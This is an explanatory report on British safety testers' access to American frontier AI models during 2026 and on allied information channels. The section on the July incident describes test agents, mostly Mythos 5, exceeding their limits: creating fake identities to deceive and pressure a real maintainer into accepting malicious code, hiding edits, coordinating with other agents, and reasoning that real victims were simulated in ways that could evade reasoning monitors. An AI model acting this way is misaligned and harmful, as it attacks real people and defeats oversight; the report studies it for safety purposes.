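G7 leaders met in France that week, and reporters expected Prime Minister Keir Starmer to raise the order with Trump. The leaders also met the heads of several AI companies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence research institute RUSI, says they did not discuss the order at that meeting and reached no firm conclusion. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions attempts at the summit to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme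 to give certain countries access to the most advanced models. Neither analysis reports an agreement on such a scheme.

### What allied governments lost

Britain kept what it had learned about the models before the order. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had tested both models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). The government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on their defences, using the institute's work. One member said the institute had found ways around the models' safeguards before the launch, including some that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances. The minister did not confirm this.

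It is not public whether UK AISI could continue testing during the order. The order covered every foreign national, and Chatham House counts foreign safety institutes among those affected. But Anthropic announced that it had disabled the models for customers and users, and UK AISI tests models under a separate arrangement. When a member of the Lords asked about the institute's work with its American counterparts, the minister said only that the government was "in touch with the US Government". UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 by late July, so any interruption lasted about six weeks at most.

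Even a short interruption could have mattered, because Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards during those weeks. CAISI tested the new filter. Anthropic does not mention UK AISI testing it in its account, although both institutes had repeatedly tested the company's filters in 2025. If UK AISI did not see the new filter before 1 July, its knowledge of the safeguards was out of date when Fable 5 went back on sale.

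The European Union had less to fall back on. Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order removed the offer days later. Leodex's *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls* reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not yet have working access.

The Next Web (2026) reported that Brussels then held talks with the White House about regaining access to the models. Later in the year, ENISA still had no access to a newer model, Mythos 5.1, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The June controls had already ended after 18 days, so they cannot have been the reason.

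Governments without early access, such as those of Japan and Canada, could have tested Fable 5 as ordinary customers, but only for the three days before it became unavailable. That was too short for even a light round of automated tests, so they could hardly have produced complete results of their own before July. They could still use Anthropic's other models, which the order did not affect.

More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls, arguing that they hampered efforts to find and repair software flaws. The Next Web reported that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had suddenly lost a tool they had built into their work. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few of them can have depended on it heavily, and they were harmed more by learning that they could lose access again.

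The American government, by contrast, came out of the dispute with promises of more information. On 30 June Anthropic promised to give US agencies earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to help with their tests, computing power, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and advance copies of its threat reports. Some of these promises built on earlier cooperation. The announcement contains no similar promises to allied governments, though Anthropic hoped the arrangement might become a starting point for global coordination.

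### Gold Eagle and the list of trusted partners

Until June, the companies chose who could use their most capable hacking models before the public could. Anthropic did this through Glasswing, and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. Officials had objected to the South Korean company, which showed that they might intervene in individual cases. With the letter of 26 June, the government approved a group of users for the first time.

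OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on the same day. According to a passage quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI gave access first to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and told officials who those partners were. OpenAI described this as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases.

On 17 July CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the White House was setting up such a process through a programme named Gold Eagle. According to Quartz (2026), a central government body would have the authority to decide which partners get access to new models. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) summarised the report, writing that the companies would need the government's approval for their lists of Glasswing and Daybreak partners.

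The White House replied that participation was voluntary and that it did not approve AI releases. The executive order of 2 June also describes its model reviews as voluntary, and OpenAI wrote of a request rather than a command. But in a post announcing the return of Fable 5, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick had said that the government worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, argued that the order against Anthropic had shown other developers what "voluntary" meant. Although companies may be free to refuse, after June they had reason to fear that refusing would lead to an export order.

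The criteria for choosing trusted partners were secret, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported in August that the government was also withholding the list of partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* found that companies were eager to join but outsiders did not understand how the programme worked. The best clue to who qualifies is the group approved on 26 June, which consisted of American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. That does not settle whether foreign companies doing the same work could join.

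Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on 4 August that it was also unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. The EU declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. There is still no public record of a foreign government or company joining the list.

UK AISI had access to Mythos 5 by late July. It may have received access as a trusted partner, through separate permission from Washington, or from Anthropic alone because no official objected. The difference would matter in a new dispute, because an agency on an official list could at least ask why it had been removed. If UK AISI's access depended only on officials not objecting, it might lose that access after a phone call to Anthropic, with no decision it could contest.

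The secret framework might also restrict what American testers can share with allies. Axios expected the framework's rules on government access to cover confidentiality and nondisclosure. Such rules would make companies more confident about handing over unreleased models. But if the rules also bar officials from sharing results outside the US government, CAISI could not warn an ally about a model.

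A University of Surrey paper on the June events recommends that countries negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. The technology agreements that Britain and Japan signed with the United States in 2025 contain no such guarantee. A useful guarantee would have to state whether an ally's testers keep their access when Washington restricts a model for everyone else.

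## The 2026 request to keep new models from British testers

UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June 2026 and was testing it again in late July. It did not get to test the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, before Anthropic released it to American organisations only on 1 September. Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them.

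### From Mythos 5.1 to the reported reversal

As in June, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and Mythos 5.1, which had looser safeguards in fields such as biology and hacking. The company rated the model's hacking skills as the strongest overall of any model it had released. British officials could use only Fable 5.1, with its safeguards on.

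Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI while giving access to similar American organisations. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, also notes that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

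One outside evaluator, the American non-profit METR, did get to query the model for ten business days before release, but its agreement covered only the model's ability to do AI research (METR 2026). METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit METR's summary. Its work was therefore no replacement for a British test of the model's abilities in hacking or biology.

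The request to both companies became public on 24 September, when Politico reported it. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises that report and one Bloomberg published the next day. The table shows who made each step public.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Made public by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations | Anthropic |
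| By 9 September | News that UK AISI did not test it first | Financial Times |
| 24 September | News that ONCD asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait for US review | Politico, from unnamed sources |
| 25 September | A British official confirms Politico's report | Bloomberg |
| 11 October | News that the administration has reversed its decision | The Telegraph |
| 10–13 November | UK AISI tests OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before release | UK AISI |

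These accounts do not give the date of the request, so it is unclear whether it caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that it did. Politico reported more cautiously that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. Anthropic had held the model back more than three weeks before Politico's report, so Butcher can be right only if the White House made the request, or a similar one, by the end of August.

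Anthropic's announcement of the model offers some support for Butcher's version. The company wrote that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to expand access to more domestic and international partners. Washington therefore had some influence over who got Mythos 5.1 from the start. But the sentence is about partners in general, and UK AISI may have lost its test because of a limit on all foreign access rather than a decision about British testing.

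It is also unclear how many models the institute missed. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which all launched on 22 September. If that link is right, Anthropic had withheld two models in a month. Stan names only Mythos 5.1, and neither company answered Kelly's questions.

### The American reasons

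A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to review new models first, to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official gave a second reason, "because they're American companies", and called this "our policy with every new frontier model".

The security argument has some merit. A model that can find unknown flaws in common software gives a head start to whoever uses it first, and American agencies wanted to use that head start for repairs. Each additional tester also increases the risk that findings, or access to a model without its filters, could leak. UK AISI had just had a serious security incident in July, although the official's reported remarks did not mention it.

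But British testing did not have to slow American repairs. In 2024 the two institutes tested the same models during the same period, and the developers received both sets of findings before release. British banks and hospitals also use much of the same software as American ones. If the Americans found a flaw and told only American organisations, the British ones would stay exposed for longer.

Washington was able to make the request because the companies are American, but that is not a reason for Britain to wait. The claim about an existing policy is harder to assess. UK AISI tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June, so a policy against British pre-deployment testing can't have applied then. A policy of letting American officials test first could have applied, because the US government also tested Fable 5 before release and nobody has said which country received it first.

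The policy may also have begun in August. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that officials met technology companies on 4 August to finalise a security review for closed models. If the official meant this review, the policy was about seven weeks old when Politico reported it.

### A delay and a request

The White House asked for a delay in British access to new models. Under the reported terms, UK AISI would receive each model after American officials had finished reviewing it. The longer the American review took, the more time the institute would lose, and the June executive order allowed the government up to 30 days with a model.

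Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and plans to release it on 31 March. If the American review takes ten days, British testers have almost three weeks before release, enough for their lighter tests and perhaps some deeper ones. If it takes 30 days, they receive the model on release day. They can still find flaws, but too late for the developer to fix them before release.

UK AISI still did not have Mythos 5.1 in late September, more than three weeks after the model's release. The White House may have intended only a delay, but the institute had already lost the chance to test the model before deployment.

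As far as the public record shows, the White House made a request, not a legal order. Butcher wrote that it had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, but Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) and Stan both describe a request. None of the three mentions a licence requirement, a legal basis or a penalty, which are normal parts of an export control such as the one in June.

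The administration's secret testing framework may include a binding promise not to share models during the American review. If so, ONCD was reminding the companies of an agreement. If there was no such promise, Anthropic and OpenAI were legally free to ignore the request.

### Why the companies complied

Neither company explained its decision. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Their reasons have to be inferred from what had happened to the companies over the summer.

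Anthropic had seen in June that the Commerce Department could force its newest models off the market within hours, and it still needed officials' goodwill to supply Mythos 5.1 to more customers. It could therefore have lost sales by refusing ONCD, but it faced no legal penalty for refusing UK AISI.

OpenAI had already agreed to the White House's June request to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which Gold also reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model".

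But fear of an export order does not fully explain OpenAI's behaviour. A source told Axios that the company was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI may have valued a good relationship with the government for its own sake, or hoped to influence the rules for later releases.

The evidence of compliance is also stronger for Anthropic, because UK AISI's director acknowledged that the company had withheld a particular model. For OpenAI, the only evidence is Kelly's reading of the Politico report. If that reading is right, the institute missed GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

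### The British response

The British government said less in public than it had in June. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that Politico's report was correct. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model, although UK AISI's website offers recruits "priority access to top models".

President Trump and Prime Minister Andy Burnham had met at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before the request became public, but the reversal seems to have come from work at a lower level. Butcher, summarising The Telegraph, credits it to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister.

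The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters article, relayed The Telegraph's report that developers could again give Britain early access without conflicting with the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. The Telegraph was thus the only source for the reported reversal, whereas a British official had confirmed the original request.

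The two reports came only 17 days apart. The US government's reasons for the change are not known. Reuters saw it as part of a softer approach to AI safety, since the president's new AI task force had said two days earlier that developers must report security incidents. Britain does not appear to have offered milder regulation in return. On 12 October, the day after The Telegraph's report, Narayan was due to give a speech arguing that leading AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves.

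The reports also differ on which companies the policy covered. Politico named OpenAI and Anthropic, but Butcher's summary of The Telegraph says the administration restored access to models from Google DeepMind as well. Either officials had also asked Google to wait, or The Telegraph's description of the restored access went beyond what the request had covered.

The more important question for Britain is whether American officials still review new models first. The administration could let companies share unreleased models with UK AISI but insist on finishing its own review beforehand. Either way, British access after 11 October depended on American officials, who had withdrawn one request but could make another.

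### The July incident in Britain's tests

On 4 August, UK AISI's *Incident Report* revealed that AI agents had taken harmful actions against real people and organisations during one of the institute's tests.

The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing hacking skills. An agent had to work alone through many steps to find a protected piece of data. As a "trusted testing partner", UK AISI could switch off the developers' filters against hacking. It also gave the agents access to the open internet, because a skilled human attacker would have it too.

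On the morning of 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. They stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs, using software to search the transcripts and experts to read them, and found 19 actions that went beyond the test:

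| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by Mythos 5. The agent researched the open-source project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent people messages and files designed to make them, or their AI coding tools, run malicious programs.

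One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts it had left behind. The maintainer rejected the malicious code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

The institute's own mistakes contributed to the incident. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. But Mythos 5 also exceeded its limits in some runs with correct instructions.

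The figures come from one hacking challenge under conditions that customers do not get, so they do not show how often Mythos 5 would attack people in ordinary use. They do show that a model could deceive real people over a long period without being told to. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that UK AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen.

### Two explanations in October

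Anthropic responded publicly on the day of the British report. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* quotes the company as saying it was working with UK AISI to learn more about the model's "understanding of its situation". If Mythos 5 had treated the maintainer as part of a simulation, its behaviour might be less worrying than if it had knowingly attacked a real person.

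The two organisations published separate investigations on 23 October. In the British one, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of the original test and ran models in them. They studied the models' written reasoning and questioned the models about what the test allowed.

Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. The researchers therefore advised testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

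This result also matters for monitoring. A company may rely on software that checks its agents' reasoning for signs of harmful intent. If an agent describes a real victim as simulated in its reasoning, the software may let the attack continue.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the nine Mythos 5 runs, one of them in depth. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they more often recognised that they were being tested.

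If newer agents do better in tests because training has improved, a company can expect them to behave better at work too. But if they behave better only when they recognise a test, their good results are weak evidence of what they will do with a company's real accounts and customers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the training explanation, so a government deciding whether to trust such agents needs someone else to examine whether they are just recognising tests.

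The British experiments also show that UK AISI could still use Anthropic's Mythos 5 after the July incident. The White House had asked the companies to hold back only new models.

### What would go unknown without a second tester

Anthropic might have discovered this behaviour itself, but one of its own searches had missed a case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth because the search left out some transcripts, an omission it noticed only while collecting material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

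CAISI also had access to Anthropic's models, so it might have found this behaviour too, or seen something similar without publishing it. But two institutes rarely run the same test. A tester that kept its agents off the internet would have avoided the July incident, but it would not have seen an agent create fake accounts to deceive a stranger. If CAISI tested that way, American officials learned of the danger from the British testers.

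Since late June, Washington had allowed approved operators of American critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5. An agent that continues an attack after its instructions run out could be dangerous inside a power company, even if the company is using it to look for weaknesses in its own network. The British report gave those operators a reason to restrict the agents' internet access and monitor what the agents do.

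The incidents also affected Anthropic's assessment of its next model, Mythos 5.1. In the system card, the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behaviour in hacking tests. Anthropic had published some of these disclosures itself, but the British report was among the most serious, so UK AISI had probably helped to lower confidence in a model that it was then unable to test.

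A second tester also has drawbacks. In July, UK AISI exposed members of the public to attacks that would not have happened without its test. It has since tightened its rules on internet access and introduced live monitoring. An American official could argue that an independent American body would provide the same check with less risk to secrets. METR's work for Anthropic is an example.

METR's agreement for Mythos 5.1 was narrow, and the White House had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews. UK AISI could test models for dangerous hacking skills and publish its findings without asking the White House. But it still needed developers to give it the models, and the September request restricted that access.

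### Whether access returned

The first clear test of the reversal came when UK AISI examined a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, about when the company launched the model. British testers therefore finished a few days before release, and in practice they again had access to OpenAI's models.

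They used a new range called Zero Energy, which took five months to build. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, describes it as a company network with no deliberately planted way in. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

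| Model | Result | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | None | None |

De Zoete wrote that UK AISI had thought the range would "hold for a lot longer". The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking, and a setup error affected the test, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do with the models. The results still supported OpenAI's judgement that both models had reached its "Critical" level for hacking ability.

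Four days were enough for this work because software could run several attempts at once. Studies with volunteers, such as measuring how much a model helps people with a biology task, would need longer, and UK AISI had estimated that they could take several weeks. It is also unclear from the dates whether American officials had finished their own review before OpenAI gave Britain the model, so the administration may have kept its rule of going first and finished in time.

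Other allies learned the results later. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) appeared on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI published its system card. An official in Tokyo or Ottawa relying on public reports therefore had no British warning about the model at launch.

It is not clear whether the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before or after its release. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy after April, so it is very unlikely to have run the test before September. This test is weaker evidence about British access than the one on GPT-6.2 Astra, because the model might already have been on the market.

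The evaluation does not show whether Anthropic had resumed sharing its models. All three models tested came from OpenAI, and UK AISI wrote only that it expected to test other companies' models in the future. It has not been established that Anthropic ever supplied Mythos 5.1 or its successor, Mythos 5.2, to the institute, though it may have done so for other tests or for unpublished work. The clear evidence of restored access concerns OpenAI, although the only model UK AISI is known to have missed was Anthropic's.

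## Channels that do not run through the US institute

Allied governments can learn about American frontier AI without the US institute by dealing directly with developers, agreeing to share information with each other, or relying on their intelligence partners. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to tell each other more about frontier AI. By November British testers again had early access to at least one American company's models, while Canadian testers had no early access to any.

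### The British-Canadian partnership

Britain and Canada announced the partnership on 13 October 2026, two days after the reported reversal of the White House request. The partnership renews an agreement from May 2024. The clauses in the table come from the Cabinet Office announcement. One clause mentions the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

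| Clause | Wording | What Canada could learn about an unreleased American model |
|---|---|---|
| Common standards for AI security | "Collaborating" and "identifying priority areas" | Nothing directly |
| Information-sharing, through Five Eyes channels where sensitive | "Will enhance" | British test findings, if the developer's terms allow |
| Lessons on domestic resilience | "Will also share" | How Britain is preparing for such models |
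| Exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and test methods | "Establishing regular exchanges" | British findings as a matter of routine, on the same condition |
| Coordinated evaluations | "Exploring" | Little, unless a developer gives Canada access |
| Staff exchanges | "Exploring" | Whatever a Canadian working in London may see |

The clauses on information are the firmest, and they are the most useful to Canada because Britain has findings to share. Only Britain and the United States could see frontier models before release, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*, which quotes Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, calling Britain's access "really, really unique". Canada can offer research in return, along with tests of models already on sale and of Chinese models that anyone can download.

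Pooling this knowledge does not give either government access to another model. When UK AISI missed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, no Canadian report could have filled the gap. More partners would not help either. *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* announced a similar agreement between the British and Australian institutes in May 2026, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) had linked Australia and Canada in March. The three agreements can spread British findings to Canberra and Ottawa, but all three countries still depend on the British institute's access.

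Other governments also took an interest in UK AISI's April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, as saying that many countries wanted to learn from the institute. She named France, Germany and Canada. France and Germany are not in the Five Eyes, so Britain could not send them sensitive findings by the route it has promised Canada.

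Britain may also need a developer's permission to pass on a finding. The announcement does not mention the developers' contracts, and an agreement between two governments cannot release UK AISI from a confidentiality promise to a company. The 2024 exchange over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a precedent for sharing, but it involved an American company's model and an American agency. A company might let British testers give Ottawa a general warning, such as that a new model is much better at hacking, but refuse to let them send the jailbreak that defeated its safeguards.

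UK AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November and published the results on 1 December. If it told Canadian colleagues the results on the day it finished, they knew 18 days before governments that relied on the published report, and a few days before OpenAI released the model. Such an exchange would be confidential, so the public record does not show whether it took place.

The clause on staff exchanges is weaker than the one in the 2024 announcement, *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*. In 2024 the two countries said they would take steps to make exchanges and secondments easier, but two years later they were "exploring" exchanges. The 2024 plans also covered sharing computing power, including some of UK AISI's priority access to a British research computer. A Canadian on secondment could learn a lot from watching a British test, but UK AISI restricts each pre-deployment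 exercise to named staff, and the developer might object to adding a third country's official to the list.

The US government has no formal part in the partnership and cannot end it. It can reduce what Britain is able to share, as it did in September by asking developers to hold back new models. It could also ask developers to forbid British testers from passing findings on. If a British report draws on American intelligence, Britain would normally need American consent before sharing the report with anyone else. None of this affects findings that UK AISI already has and that no contract restricts.

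### Britain's agreements with Google DeepMind

On 11 December 2025 Britain announced two agreements with Google DeepMind. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which the company signed with DSIT, Britain's technology ministry, covers public services and science as well as security. Google DeepMind is to provide UK AISI with "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchange more technical information with it, including signs that AI progress is speeding up, which a tester can't easily detect by examining one finished model.

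The other agreement is a research agreement between Google DeepMind and UK AISI. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, list shared access to the company's models, data and ideas, and joint publications. The first subjects include monitoring a model's written reasoning and AI's effects on people's wellbeing and the economy. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* says this work adds to their existing model testing, which Isaac and Larter date to November 2023. An ally would learn about monitoring methods from the joint papers, but probably not about the next Gemini model.

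The wider memorandum is therefore the one that matters for early warning, but it guarantees little. It does not define "priority" or promise access before release. It is voluntary, not legally binding, and lasts for 36 months. It does not address whether Britain may share findings with other governments, and it does not override any binding agreements between the two sides, so a confidentiality contract could still forbid such sharing.

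The other party to the memorandum is also American. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed it, but the company named in it is Google LLC of Mountain View, California. An American export order would bind that company regardless of its commitments in the memorandum.

The arrangement seemed to work well at first. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Narayan told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that UK AISI was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. But if Butcher is right that UK AISI had to regain access to Google DeepMind's models too in October, the memorandum had failed to protect British access within ten months, even though there was no export order.

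### Proposals for a legal power

UK AISI's lack of legal power over developers could end only through legislation, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. Several groups have proposed something of the kind:

- *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a 2025 paper on British AI policy, proposed a flexible regulator for the development of the most advanced AI.
- The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, called in July 2026 for a regulator able to compel access for testing, set conditions for a model's release and step in when it causes harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).
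- A committee of MPs published the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. It counts the "lack of statutory powers for model access" among ten gaps in Britain's approach.

The government's main objection is that Britain could lose its existing access if it passed a law. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made this argument to the BBC on 6 December and said that no country could pass such a law alone. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, also cites a Guardian report that officials feared UK AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

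Reynolds has a point about bargaining power, since a developer that disliked the law could sell its model elsewhere first and make British companies wait. But Britain lost early access in September without having passed any such law, so not having one does not guarantee access either. Ministers have not entirely ruled out legislation. Narayan said in the summer that it might eventually be part of the answer, and the government is consulting on a bill about the loss of control over AI agents, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Modern Robotics' *Encryption warning* (2026).

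The kind of law Byrne describes would also fail to cover some of the models that matter most. Anthropic was not selling Mythos 5.1 in Britain, for example, so a condition on British sales would not have given UK AISI grounds to demand it. Parliament could instead impose a duty on any developer doing business in Britain, even if it did not sell the model there. Washington could then order the company to refuse, and the company would have to break one country's law or leave the British market.

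*Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, a policy research group, favours a narrow law on frontier safety but argues that UK AISI should not become the regulator, because this would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. In 2025 companies gave British testers unprotected models and documents on where their safeguards were weak. They might share less with an agency that could use the material to punish them. The separate regulator proposed by the Ada Lovelace Institute would partly avoid this, though companies would still worry about what the testers told it.

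Lawmakers would have to decide what the power covers, whoever holds it. eWeek points out that testing a model by itself differs from testing an agent with tools, passwords and an internet connection. UK AISI's July incident happened with such agents. If a law required companies to submit only the bare model, testers might be unable to find this behaviour.

### Depending less on early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to put more of its effort into work that no developer can stop. They propose that it help British firms become trusted testers and set requirements for those that test AI in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify the firms. They also want the institute to do more research on subjects such as identifying AI agents and tracing what they do. They concede that supporting the testing industry would require a wider mandate, and warn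 against overstretching the technical staff.

This would make the institute more useful at home and protect it if access failed again. It would do less for a government that wants to know about a model before release, because a certified British firm would have to ask the same American companies for access.

Researchers at two universities want to reduce dependence on American AI. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) recommends running advanced models on local computers to protect against a "foreign kill switch", and adding loss of access to national risk registers. It casts doubt on freely downloadable models as a sufficient fallback. The United States has reportedly considered restricting its own use of Chinese open models, and if it asked allies to do the same, it would control both their main supply of models and their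 fallback.

The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) goes further, proposing that Britain build advanced AI with Canada, France, Japan and South Korea in a consortium modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. The researchers estimate that Britain hosts about 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 per cent. The Surrey paper describes competing head-to-head with the United States and China as all but impossible for a single country, and the Oxford researchers also doubt that any middle power could reach the frontier alone.

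Both plans mainly address the risk of losing access to American models. A consortium's own model would keep British hospitals running during another export order, but it would not show what OpenAI's next model can do. Building one could help indirectly by training people who know how frontier models behave and can make better guesses about the American ones. That would take years. The Surrey proposal for access guarantees between governments could work sooner if Washington agreed to one.

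### The cryptographic weaknesses of late 2026

The third route ran through the intelligence agencies, and in December 2026 it carried a finding from American models that their developers had not released. The models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments and messages private. The public learned of this in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Source | What became public |
|---|---|---|
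| 2 December | NSA | AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems "currently in use" |
| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | The discovery was new, valid and separate from research Anthropic had just published |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Unreleased models had found weaknesses, separately at the two companies |
| 6 December | Reuters | The NSA was considering restrictions on cryptography research by AI companies |

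Anthropic's published research from 30 November could have been confused with the unpublished discoveries. The published research described a theoretical attack on post-quantum cryptography, the newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers, while the unpublished discoveries affected older methods that people were still using.

Ollie Whitehouse, the British centre's chief technology officer, told journalists that the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) gives no date for this. The centre knew by 3 December, but it might have known for weeks or have heard only shortly before the NSA's public warning. It is also unclear how much the Americans told it. Whitehouse was willing to call the discovery valid, which suggests that British experts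 had seen the details, though they may have relied on the NSA's judgement.

In public, Britain added little to what the Americans had said. Whitehouse would not name the affected algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. He referred questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, to the NSA. He said there was no immediate threat and that he did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

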